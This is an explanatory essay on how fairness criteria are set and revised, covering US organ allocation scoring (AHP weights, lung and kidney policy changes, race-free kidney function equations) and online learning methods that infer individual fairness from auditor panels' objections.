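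Averaging weights takes into account how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. Suppose each group gives its first choice a weight of 4/7, its second 2/7 and its third 1/7. Each criterion then has an average weight of 1/3, which is a usable rule, though no group proposed it. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the doctors claim to care only about urgency, its average weight rises from 33% to 48%. The result also depends on the make-up of the panel. Counting the doctors twice would raise the weight of urgency to 39% even if everyone were honest.

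Another option is to let each region follow its own residents' judgements. No region then outvotes another, but patients with the same needs get different treatment in different regions, and small pools waste organs. Okada (2026) studies this trade-off mathematically in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*. In a made-up example, region X has 90 donated kidneys a year, region Y has 50, and they have equally many patients. With separate lists, each region loses 10 kidneys because it can't find a suitable patient in time, so X performs 80 transplants and Y performs 40.

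Suppose a shared list saves 16 of those 20 kidneys, allowing 136 transplants. If it treats all patients alike, each region gets 68, and X has a reason to leave. A rule that guarantees X its 80 still gives Y 56, which is 16 more than before. Okada proposes adjusting priorities in this way, so that the shared list redistributes no more transplants than pooling adds. The drawback is that a patient in Y still has a worse chance of a transplant than a similar patient in X.

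Discussion can change the rankings. The coordinators might hear from people who have waited ten years and move waiting time above urgency, while keeping nearness first. Waiting time then beats each of the other criteria by two groups to one. The groups still disagree about what matters most, but none of them now ranks waiting time last. Discussion can also entrench a disagreement, and senior people may sway others, so a committee still needs a way to reach a decision once discussion ends.

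### From categories to a score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules for allocating organs from deceased donors. When a kidney becomes available, software ranks the patients who could receive it. The kidney rules sort patients into ranked categories. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) explains that these categories create hard boundaries, such as the one between patients inside and outside a circle around the donor hospital.

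In December 2018 the OPTN's board approved a framework called continuous distribution, which replaces the categories with a single score for each patient. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys & Pancreata Request for Feedback* defines its parts. An attribute is a criterion for ranking patients, such as medical urgency. A rating scale sets how much preference a patient gets on that attribute, which can be written as a number r from 0 to 1. A weight w reflects the attribute's relative importance. Together they give the composite allocation score:

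S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weights add up to 1, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. A score removes the sharp cutoffs between categories. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes a draft scale that gives a patient within 50 nautical miles of the donor the full rating for nearness. The rating then falls to 0.85 at 250 miles, 0.25 at 500 and zero at 5,181. A patient at 251 miles rates only 0.003 below one at 249, whereas a circle with a radius of 250 miles would put them in different categories. A score also lets a high rating on one attribute make up for a low rating on another, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

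### Weights from pairwise comparisons

The OPTN used the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, to collect opinions about the weights. People find it hard to give an attribute an exact weight, such as 57% for urgency, so AHP asks them to compare two attributes at a time and say how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

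Suppose someone says that urgency counts twice as much as waiting time, and waiting time twice as much as distance. If distance has one share, waiting time has two and urgency four. That makes seven shares, so the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Two patients, Ana and Ben, are waiting for the same kidney:

| | Urgency | Waiting time | Distance | Score with weights 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | Score with weights 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 |
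|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Ana gets the kidney under the original weights. If people come to think that urgency and waiting time matter equally, with each still counting twice as much as distance, Ben gets it. Ana leads by 0.4 on urgency and Ben by 0.7 on waiting time, so she gets the kidney only if urgency has more than 1.75 times the weight of waiting time.

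People's answers seldom fit together so neatly. Someone might add that urgency counts eight times as much as distance, although their other two answers imply four. AHP puts all the ratios into a square table A and looks for weights w that satisfy

Aw = λw

for the largest possible number λ. In this case the weights are 64%, 26% and 10%. If the answers are perfectly consistent, λ equals the number of attributes, here 3. It rises as the answers conflict, which gives researchers a way to spot careless responses. In this example it is 3.05, a minor inconsistency. If the same person had said that distance counts twice as much as urgency, their answers would form a cycle. AHP would then return equal weights, with λ at 3.5.

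To combine several people's answers, researchers usually take the geometric mean of each ratio. If one person says urgency counts four times as much as waiting time and another says a quarter as much, the geometric mean is 1, so the two judgements cancel out. An ordinary average would be about 2.1, which favours urgency without justification. Applied to the doctors, patients and coordinators, the method gives each criterion a weight of 1/3. AHP therefore produces a rule even where majority voting ranks the criteria in a cycle. But the weights alone don't show whether everybody thinks the criteria are equally important or nobody does.

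### What 431 people preferred for kidneys

The OPTN ran an AHP exercise on its website from 27 January to 23 March 2022. Of the 431 people who took part, 65% were professionals at transplant hospitals and 10% were patients, a category that includes recipients and their families. Most of the others worked in organ procurement, laboratories or research, and about 1% came from the general public.

They compared eight kinds of patient in all 28 possible pairs. Medically urgent patients, meaning those who can no longer have dialysis, had the strongest claim, followed by patients who are extremely hard to match biologically. Children and people who had once donated an organ came next, with opinion split between these two groups. They were followed by patients expected to live long with the kidney, patients who had waited 10 to 15 years, and "safety net" patients, who need a kidney after a liver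 transplant. Patients who merely lived near the donor hospital came last. Apart from the split over children and former donors, all the overall preferences that Larkin reports fit this order, so they did not form a cycle.

This agreement partly results from combining many people's judgements. Larkin found that the weights varied between groups and that people within each group also disagreed, so many comparisons ended in moderate preferences or near-balance. The overall figures lean towards the views of hospital professionals. To offset this, Larkin also calculated a version that gave all six groups equal weight, but there the four or so members of the general public counted for as much as about 280 hospital professionals. Larkin warns that the exercise was not a public opinion survey, and this applies to both versions.

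The answers also depended on the distances people imagined. Four days after the exercise opened, the OPTN clarified that the comparison was between a nearby patient and one so distant that the kidney would need a very long flight. Without such a range, a question about the importance of distance is unclear, because the answer for ten miles differs from the answer for two thousand.

Some participants left comments giving reasons that a weight cannot express. One living donor had been told that donors who later needed a kidney would move to the top of the list, and thought that anything less would be bad faith. The OPTN could break that promise by changing the weights, even if the new weights were better. Others said that nearness should count for more when a kidney is of poor quality and might not survive a long journey. A fixed weight for distance can't represent that view, because the score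 adds up the attributes separately.

### From opinions to computed weights

The kidney committee drew up an initial set of weights after considering the public's weights alongside its own priorities and the legal requirements. To deal with problems such as the poor-quality kidney, it added donor modifiers, which change the weight of an attribute for certain kinds of donor. In spring 2022 it asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses US transplant data, to simulate its proposals.

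After seeing the results, the committee began working with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The committee now set goals for the system first, and the researchers then searched for the weights that would best balance them. According to Temple, the goals included equal access regardless of how hard patients are to match, no loss of access for blood types O and B, and shorter journeys for kidneys. Several goals were to keep a group's priority close to what it already had.

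In the public exercise, the weight on waiting time expressed how much people thought waiting should count, but the optimisation sets it to whatever number produces the desired results, so the value judgements lie in the goals. This is reasonable, since patients care about who gets a kidney and not about the weights. But the public exercise has less influence than its participants may have expected, because they compared kinds of patient and never chose between projected results.

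The search needs fast software because ten attributes, with weights in steps of five percentage points, allow about ten million combinations. At an hour for each simulation, one computer would need more than 1,100 years to try them all. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues write in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) that policymakers' tools had advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. Their approach uses a faster simulator, which lets a committee compare many more policies before it votes. This helps the committee find the weights that serve its goals, though it still has to choose those goals itself. Larkin and Temple are among the paper's co-authors, so the people who ran the public process also helped to develop the method.

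Those goals changed in September 2023, when the OPTN's board told the committee to reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused and the number that go to patients out of turn. The simulator could not yet predict whether a kidney would go unused. By November 2024 the registry had a version that could, although it slightly underestimated how many would and could not reliably predict how long kidneys would spend on ice.

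### Lungs: the score in use

Lung allocation has used a composite score since March 2023. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the score's weights before and after a recent change.

| Attribute | Old weight (%) | New weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years with one | 25 | 23.61 |
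| Difficulty of matching (blood type, immune system, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being a child | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Nearness to the donor | 10 | 15 |

The OPTN made the first revision in September 2023, within about six months of the launch, changing the blood-type rules to improve access for type O patients. These patients can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, while those donors' lungs can also go to other patients. The revision was a correction because it served the existing aim of not letting biology decide who gets a lung.

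*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the score. Short patients and women gained better access, but type O patients remained at a disadvantage and lungs travelled further. Most of these findings come from comparing the periods before and after the launch, so other changes in transplant medicine may explain part of the improvement.

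The second revision arose from a different problem. Organisations that recover organs are supposed to offer them in list order, but sometimes skip patients, for example to place an organ quickly before it spoils. Under the score, patients from many distant hospitals can appear near the top of the same list, which means more calls and longer flights. In February 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, told it to act on "potentially widespread non-compliance" with the allocation rules (HRSA, 2025). In October HRSA reported that skipping had risen for lungs at about the time the score was introduced.

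On 20 November 2025 the board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase in the weight on nearness, from 10% to 15%. The lung committee had been unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system then. Skipping was already falling towards its earlier level, and the committee had little time for modelling (OPTN, 2025). Its simulations linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list, and short patients remained vulnerable even at 15%. The committee voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that 15% and a new distance scale would be the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting at once.

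The increase in weight from 10% to 15% understates how much nearness now counts, because the distance scale changed too. Under the old formulas, a patient 400 nautical miles from the donor gained about 1.3 points out of 100 over a patient 1,000 miles away, compared with 9 points under the new ones. Most of that increase comes from the steeper scale, since raising the weight alone would have brought the gain to only 1.9 points. Having blood type O instead of AB is worth 4.72 points, so being 600 miles nearer used to matter much less than that difference in blood type and now matters almost twice as much.

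The change counts as a reweighting of the criteria. The board made it because it wanted hospitals and procurement organisations to follow the list, and nobody argued that nearby patients deserve lungs more. This can be a good reason even on grounds of fairness, because patients whom the rules favour gain nothing if somebody skips them. But it also means that people who broke the rules helped to change them, and that patients who are hard to match bore part of the burden.

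The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, according to the monitoring plan, and HRSA tells hospitals to update their materials in *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*. The public could comment only afterwards, until 3 July (HRSA, 2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, campaigned against the change with the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation and 17 other patient organisations. They wanted the OPTN to reconsider and complete the missing modelling. In a sample message for supporters, the Foundation says that the decision ignored unanimous expert warnings. This fairly describes the committee's discomfort but omits the conditional vote for this option.

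It will be hard to tell whether the change worked. Closer scrutiny may already have discouraged skipping between August 2025 and May 2026, so the monitoring plan sensibly treats those months as a separate period. If skipping stays low after May, the new weights may be the reason, or hospitals may be avoiding it because they know HRSA is watching.

### The kidney plan on hold

The dispute over skipping also stopped the kidney plan. In July 2025, HRSA announced that the OPTN would pause all new work on continuous distribution until it had made real progress on skipping (*Modernization in Action*, 2025). The kidney committee turned to other projects. The OPTN's proposal to speed up placement of kidneys at risk of going unused also went back for revision that month (OPTN, 2025).

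HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) describes a new draft protocol for such kidneys, which officials were reviewing in January. OPTN (2026) reported that skipping had declined by April, but parts of the work were still in development or paused. HRSA's August update (2026) announced neither a restart of the kidney plan nor a final decision on the lung weights. Kidneys therefore still go to patients by ranked category, and the weights that the public helped to shape in 2022 have never been used to allocate them.

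### Taking race out of kidney function

One change to the kidney waiting list that did go through concerned how doctors estimate kidney function before they list a patient. They use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. From 1999, widely used equations multiplied the estimate for Black patients by a fixed factor (1.159 in the 2009 version), because Black participants in the original studies had, on average, more creatinine at the same level of kidney function.

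This mattered because adults who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time only when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 had an adjusted estimate of 20.9, so she had to wait. If her unadjusted estimate fell by 2 a year, the factor delayed her start by about 16 months, and everyone who started in the meantime moved ahead of her.

In September 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race. The OPTN banned race-based estimates from July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to look for Black patients on their lists whom the old equations had delayed, and to apply for the waiting time those patients had lost.

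New evidence explains part of this reform. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who published the new equation in 2021, tested it on people whose kidney function researchers had also measured more directly. These are the typical errors they found:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| With race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

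The old equation overestimated the kidney function of Black patients, which supports their complaint that it delayed their access to transplants. But the new equation is no more accurate by this measure. It underestimates Black patients' kidney function by about as much, and its error for everyone else is larger. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify the switch. Someone who prefers the new equation may think that overestimating a sick patient's kidney function does more harm than underestimating it, or that race is a social category with no place in a medical formula. Both are value judgements that had gained support by 2021.

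One way to separate the two is to imagine a future study finding that an equation with race is clearly more accurate for everybody. A doctor persuaded only by the evidence would bring race back, while one who objects to racial formulas in principle would not. For the first doctor, the reform was a correction, because the criterion was still that patients with equally poor kidney function may start waiting at the same point. For the second, it added a new criterion, that race must not affect the estimate.

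The credit for lost waiting time relies mainly on the old criterion. If patients with equal kidney function should start waiting at the same time, those who started late because of a faulty estimate should get that time back. However, the credit also treats the new equation as correct for past years. It doesn't increase the supply of kidneys, so moving one patient up the list moves another down. The OPTN accepted that consequence for this group, but its decision doesn't settle what the operators of other systems owe to people whom an old criterion disadvantaged.

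According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the credit led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, but transplant rates have since begun to decline. Experts it cites suspect that the cause is obstacles to getting on the list, which a credit for people already listed can't remove. The decline may also be a normal result of a one-time credit, whose effect fades as the patients who received it get their kidneys.

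The OPTN later removed race from its index of donor kidney quality too. The same objection applied to both formulas, but each had its own committee work, software and monitoring.

### Why some revisions took months and others decades

| Revision | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung points for blood type | Launch of the score, March 2023 | Change in force, September 2023 | 6 months |
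| Lung weight on nearness | HRSA's finding, October 2025 | Change in force, May 2026 | 7 months |
| Race in kidney function estimates | First widely used equation, 1999 | OPTN ban, July 2022 | 23 years |
| Composite score for kidneys | Framework approved, December 2018 | No adoption announced by August 2026 | Over 7 years |

The blood-type change was quick because it was narrow and served an aim the OPTN had already accepted. The race adjustment lasted longer partly because it was part of a laboratory calculation, so few patients knew of it and doctors considered it a technical matter. The ban followed within ten months of the task force's recommendation.

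The kidney score has been slow because each step depended on earlier ones. The committee spent much of 2020 and 2021 choosing attributes and rating scales before it could ask the public to compare them. The new goals of 2023 then required a new simulator, and work paused eight months after the simulator was ready. Some of this time produced better evidence, but the public's comparisons date from early 2022, and a committee that resumes the work should check whether people still agree with them.

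The board raised the weight on nearness in lung allocation quickly by acting before the committee had finished its modelling or the public had commented. As a safeguard, the board's emergency rule setting the new weights expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

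## Learning a fairness criterion from people's objections

When the US organ network asked people to weigh one kind of patient against another, some gave reasons that no weight could express. Another approach is to show people a system's actual decisions and ask only whether it treated two particular people too differently, so nobody has to state a criterion. Software adjusts the decisions until objections become rare, and adjusts them again if people start to object to different things. The mathematical guarantees behind this approach only partly support using it to keep up with changing values.

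### Recognising unfairness without a rule

Individual fairness needs a metric for how different any two people are, and few people could write one down. A loan officer would struggle to explain why two applicants are 0.2 apart and not 0.3, but she might see at once that it is wrong to give one an 80% chance of a loan and the other 50%. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) built a method on this ability in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*. They imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot put it into numbers.

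In Gillen and colleagues' model, a group of applicants arrives in each round and the software gives each one a probability of approval. An auditor then lists every pair whose probabilities differ by more than the people do, without saying by how much. The software estimates how far apart the people in each pair are and keeps the gap between their probabilities within that estimate. An objection therefore means that the estimate was too large. If the gap is as large as the estimate allows and the auditor doesn't object, the estimate was not too large. The software uses both kinds of response to narrow down the distances. They prove that violations above any chosen size occur in only a limited number of rounds, however long the system runs.

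The proof needs strong assumptions. The auditor must catch every violation and must never change their mind. Their sense of difference must also be a Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, y) = ‖A(x − y)‖

which subtracts one person's features from the other's, weights the differences using a fixed table of numbers A, and takes the length of the result. Under any such distance, the difference between incomes of €20,000 and €30,000 counts exactly as much as the difference between €200,000 and €210,000. Many auditors would disagree.

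*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022; first appeared in 2020) removed all three assumptions. The auditor has to report only one unfairly treated pair per round, and the distances need not follow any formula as long as they are non-negative and the same in both directions. The proofs don't rely on the distances staying the same, so the auditor can judge by a different standard in every round.

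That approach still relied on a single auditor, whose biases would become the system's, and assumed that the lender learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) replaces the auditor with a panel whose members may disagree, and assumes that the lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves.

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) lets an organisation combine the auditors' objections by almost any rule, provided an extra objection never causes a complaint to fail. For example, a panel of five could uphold a complaint if at least four members object or if one particular member does. An organisation could use such a rule to let a representative of a disadvantaged group uphold complaints alone.

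### One round of the panel method

The method of Bechavod and Roth repeats the same steps in every round. For a lender, they are:

1. The lender sets a policy, π, which gives every possible applicant a probability of approval.
2. A batch of applicants arrives, for example 20 people.
3. A panel of auditors convenes. Its members can differ from those in the last round.
4. The lender draws its decisions at random according to the policy. The panel looks at the probabilities and reports one pair to which enough auditors object, if there is one.
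5. The lender updates its policy, using the objection and the repayments of the people it approved.

Suppose applicant x has a higher chance of approval than applicant y. Auditor i objects if

π(x) − π(y) > dᵢ(x, y) + α

where dᵢ(x, y) is how different the auditor considers the two people to be, from 0 to 1, and α is the tolerance. The lender never asks for dᵢ, which only describes the judgement behind the auditor's objections. The panel upholds an objection if at least a share γ of its members make it.

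For example, x has a probability of 0.8 and y has 0.5, so the gap is 0.3. Five auditors put the difference between the two people at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.05, they accept gaps of up to 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. Three of them therefore object, and the complaint is upheld if half the panel is enough. If the third auditor later comes to see the difference as 0.3, they will accept a gap of up to 0.35, only two auditors will object, and the complaint will fail.

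The auditors have to see the probabilities, not just the decisions. Suppose two identical applicants compete for one loan and the lender tosses a fair coin. Each has a 0.5 probability of getting the loan, so the gap between them is zero and nobody should object. But an auditor who saw only the result would see two identical applicants treated differently, and would object every time.

An upheld objection changes only the next policy, so the applicant who had a 50% chance and lost gets nothing from her complaint unless the lender separately reopens her case. She also cannot base a complaint on a comparison with someone who applied in a different round. Gillen and colleagues limited comparisons to a single round so that choices made before the software had learned anything would not bind later ones. They also note that if the fairness constraint applied across rounds, no algorithm could guarantee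 both accurate decisions and few violations. The limit leaves a lender free to adopt a new standard, but it also means that the method offers no remedy to people judged under the old one.

### The pivotal auditor

In the example, the panel's verdict on this pair always matches that of the auditor who puts the difference at 0.2. If the gap is large enough for that auditor to object, the two stricter auditors also object, which makes three objections. If that auditor accepts the gap, so do the two more lenient ones. Bechavod and Roth prove that every pair has such a pivotal auditor, whatever policy the lender uses. The pivotal auditor is the one who completes the required share when the auditors are counted from strictest to most lenient on that pair.

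| Share needed to uphold | Objections needed | Pivotal auditor's distance | Largest gap the panel accepts | Is a gap of 0.3 acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one auditor | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Half | 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | No |
| 80% | 4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Everyone | 5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Yes |

The required share therefore influences the criterion as much as the auditors' opinions do. The lender can change it without asking the auditors anything new, because their objections don't depend on it.

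The pivotal auditor also determines which changes of mind affect the system. If half the panel can uphold a complaint, the strictest auditor's limit could rise from 0.05 to 0.15 and the most lenient auditor's could fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and the panel would still accept gaps of up to 0.25. The auditors would agree more closely, but applicants would see no difference. A change by the pivotal auditor alone can alter the rule at once. This protects the system from extreme opinions, but the system may also miss a real change in values until that change reaches the middle of the panel.

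A different auditor can cast the deciding vote on each pair, so the combined set of judgements can be one that no individual auditor holds. Suppose three auditors compare Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe, and a complaint is upheld if two of them object.

| | Xavier and Yasmin | Yasmin and Zoe | Xavier and Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Auditor 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Auditor 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
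| Panel | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

With no tolerance, the panel requires the lender to treat Xavier like Yasmin and Yasmin like Zoe. Xavier and Zoe must then have equal chances too, although two of the three auditors consider them very different. The algorithm still works with such a panel because it doesn't require the distances to be consistent with one another. But the lender must follow a rule that only one auditor would have chosen.

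Panels also have more work to do than single auditors. Bechavod points out that if each member reports only one pair, they may all name different pairs and miss one to which a majority objects. Members therefore have to list all their objections, unless one member's objection is enough to uphold a complaint. With 20 applicants, there are 190 pairs to consider in every round.

### How an objection becomes a penalty

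To update its policy, the lender looks for one that keeps the following total low over all the rounds so far:

errors + C × (π(x) − π(y))

An error is approving someone who would not repay or refusing someone who would. Here x and y are the pair the panel reported in a given round, and C is the weight of fairness relative to accuracy. If C is 10, the pair with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 adds 3 to the total. Narrowing the gap to 0.25 would reduce that to 2.5.

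Bechavod and Roth narrow the gap between the approval probabilities of two applicants, x and y, by adding invented records to the training data. They add C copies of x marked as having failed to repay and C copies of y marked as having repaid. A policy that approves x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.5 is wrong about each copy of x 80% of the time and each copy of y 50% of the time. Each pair of copies therefore adds 1.3 expected errors, which is 1 plus the gap of 0.3. Ordinary software that learns to make fewer errors will then also narrow the gap.

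The penalty depends only on the gap between x's and y's chances, so the lender can satisfy the panel by raising y's to 0.55 or by lowering x's to 0.75. The lender chooses between these based on accuracy, so if both are good risks, it has a reason to raise y's chance. But the method doesn't rule out making someone worse off to settle a complaint.

If the weight C is too large, the lender learns slowly whom to approve, but if it is too small, the lender can benefit from ignoring the panel. A lender who changes policy every round may be more accurate than any fixed policy, and that advantage can offset the penalties for breaching fairness in every round. Bechavod therefore starts the weight at zero, raises it after objections and slowly lowers it when there are none.

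### What the guarantees promise

The guarantees concern regret, which measures how much worse a learning system has done over time than the best fixed policy chosen with hindsight. Here the comparison includes only policies that no panel would have faulted in any round:

Regret = total errors of the lender's policies − total errors of the best such fixed policy

Bechavod and Roth prove that over T rounds, both the regret and the number of rounds with an upheld objection grow no faster than T^(4/5), apart from factors that don't depend on T. If the lender runs the system for 32 times as many rounds, the limit on rounds with an upheld objection is only 16 times as high, so the maximum share of such rounds halves, and it approaches zero as the system keeps running.

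This algorithm tracks every candidate rule separately, which is impractical when there are many. Their more practical version has an exponent of 41/45, so halving the guaranteed share takes about 2,400 times as many rounds. Bechavod reduced the exponent to 5/6, which lowers that factor to 64. The factor would be 16 if the lender could observe everyone's outcome.

The factors that don't depend on T also matter. In Bechavod's theorem for a lender who observes everyone's outcome, one of them is 1/α, where α is the tolerance. If α is 0.05, this factor is 20, and 20 × T^(3/4) is smaller than T only after 160,000 rounds. At one round a day, that takes more than 400 years, so a regulator could not use the theorem to promise applicants anything within their lifetimes. A real system could do much better, because such bounds describe the worst case, in which an opponent picks the applicants and panels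 to cause as much trouble as possible.

### When the panels change their minds

Both bounds hold even if the panels apply a new standard in every round, so a lender can keep upheld objections rare while values change. The weakness is the benchmark, a single fixed policy that every panel would have accepted. One such policy always exists, because a lender who gives everybody the same chance of a loan leaves no gap for anyone to object to. But as the panels' standards diverge, few other policies may qualify as benchmarks.

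Suppose each round has 100 applicants from each of three groups: steady earners, of whom 90 would repay; people who took time off to care for a parent, of whom 50 would; and seasonal workers, of whom 10 would. For the first ten years, the panels consider all interrupted earnings alike, so carers and seasonal workers must have the same chance of a loan. Then people come to think that years spent caring should not count against applicants, and for the next ten years the panels require carers to have the same chance as steady earners. The tolerance is set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

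| Policy | Wrong decisions per 300 applicants | Early panels | Later panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve steady earners only | 70 | Accept | Object |
| Approve steady earners and carers | 70 | Object | Accept |
| Give everyone the same chance | 150 | Accept | Accept |

Neither standard reduces the lender's accuracy while it is in force. But a fixed policy that satisfies both must treat all three groups alike, and it makes the wrong decision for half the applicants, or 150 in every round. A tolerance of 0.05 would reduce this only to 142. So a lender could have no regret and still make 150 wrong decisions in every round, even though the current panel would always have accepted a policy that makes 70.

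The lender might do better than the guarantee requires, since it can change its policy when the panels change. But the practical algorithms refit the policy to the whole history of objections. After the change, ten years of old penalties still push the lender to treat carers like seasonal workers, while new penalties push it to treat them like steady earners. The lender can reduce both kinds of penalty by treating everyone more alike. So a standard that people have given up still shapes decisions, and the record of upheld objections may look good throughout.

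Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, measures how far scores must move to satisfy several standards at once. Take four people with scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, under an old standard that allows neighbouring scores to differ by up to 1/3. A new standard allows a difference of at most 1/6 between the first two people and between the last two. The system can meet it by moving each score by 1/12. If it must also keep to the old standard, at least one score has to move by 1/6. If nobody yet knows whether the new standard will apply to those pairs or to the middle pair, a system that satisfies every possibility has to move some scores by 1/4, three times the 1/12 needed for the new standard alone. With n people, committing before the standard is known can require moving scores up to n − 1 times as far as waiting would. Loosening a standard requires no movement, since scores that satisfied the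 stricter one still comply.

### Comparing the lender with a moving benchmark

A better test would compare the lender with a policy that changes when people's values do. *Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments* (2023) distinguishes static regret, which uses one fixed comparison, from dynamic regret, which uses a sequence of them:

Dynamic regret = total errors of π₁, π₂, …, π_T − total errors of u₁, u₂, …, u_T

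Here π₁ is the lender's policy in round 1 and u₁ is the benchmark's. Each benchmark policy only has to satisfy its own round's panel. In the example, the benchmark approves steady earners for ten years, then adds carers, and makes 70 wrong decisions in every round. A lender with low dynamic regret has to do nearly as well as the benchmark.

No learner can keep up with a benchmark that changes arbitrarily in every round, so the guarantees depend on how often it changes. Suppose a lender's regret over any period of τ rounds is at most √τ. Over 10,000 rounds with no change, its regret is at most 100. Three evenly spaced changes create four periods of 2,500 rounds, each with regret of at most 50, so the limit rises to 200. If the benchmark changes every round, the limit is 10,000, which guarantees nothing.

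Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, prove guarantees of this general kind. They note that in many problems a fixed benchmark may not exist, because no single action satisfies the constraints of every round, even though each round's constraints can be satisfied separately. Their algorithm limits regret over every unbroken stretch of rounds at once, so it does not require knowing when a change will come. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also gives a bound against a moving benchmark, and it does not require knowing in advance how far the benchmark will move. This is useful for value change because nobody can predict how much opinion will shift.

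An algorithm can follow gradual changes in a constraint more easily than sudden ones. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) bounds total violations over T rounds at order √(Tδ) + Tδ when the constraint moves by at most δ per round, and at order T^(3/4) when it can change arbitrarily. Over 10,000 rounds with δ at 0.001, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 13 and 1,000. Such an algorithm would therefore suit a fairness standard that shifts slowly as one generation replaces another better than one that changes suddenly after a scandal.

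One way to adapt to a change is to discard older data. *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that runs several copies of a learner over periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and restarts each copy when its period ends. The system combines the copies' decisions, giving more weight to copies that have done well. After a change, it can shift weight to the copies that have used only recent data. Doubling the period lengths keeps the number of copies small.

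Zhao and colleagues designed this for data drift. They cite a news report that lending algorithms had become more discriminatory towards African Americans during the pandemic. Their system is a form of correction, since it tries to keep satisfying demographic parity or equal opportunity as the data change. A lender could use the same method with panels, so that a copy started last month would learn only from last month's objections. But the guarantees would not carry over automatically, because a panel provides less information about the constraint. The decision-makers in Bechavod, Lu and Roth's work know their own constraints, and the algorithm in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* receives the whole constraint after each decision. A panel identifies only one pair, and the software must infer the rest.

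A moving benchmark also follows changes in the panels' verdicts that don't come from changes in values. People often answer close cases inconsistently, so a pivotal auditor's verdict can flip between rounds when nobody's values have changed, and new panel members can also change the verdict. If such flips continue at a steady rate, the number of changes grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the guarantee no longer holds. An algorithm that quickly discounts old verdicts will respond sooner to a real change of values, but also more to noise.

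### What happened with real people

The four papers on auditors contain proofs but no trials with human panels. Shah tested a related method with real people, using the records of criminal defendants from the COMPAS dispute. Participants were asked directly which defendants were alike (similarity questions) and how far the risk scores of similar defendants could differ (tolerance questions), instead of the study waiting for objections.

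Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of African-American defendants, and ten judged 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, using profiles that omitted race. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Shah then fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority's answers. This distance can be applied to new pairs, but it brings back the assumption that Bechavod, Jung and Wu had removed.

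For the tolerance questions, Shah recruited 30 Black and 30 White respondents online, who together gave 12,000 answers. The typical Black respondent had a 50% chance of accepting a gap of 0.039, and the typical White respondent a gap of 0.063. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. Differences within each group were larger. A stricter measure was the largest gap up to which a person accepted at least 90% of cases. On this measure, the middle half of White respondents ranged from 0.035 to 0.178. A panel drawn from either group could therefore set very different standards depending on its members.

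Shah also proves that, in one family of cases, similarity answers alone are enough to find a revision that moves scores at most twice as far as necessary, and that the number of answers needed does not grow with the number of people. Getting within a small percentage of the smallest possible movement also requires tolerance answers, and halving that percentage takes about four times as many. A regulator who can accept a rough revision may therefore need to ask far fewer questions. The study measured respondents' standards only once, so it did not test whether the method could keep up when people change their minds.

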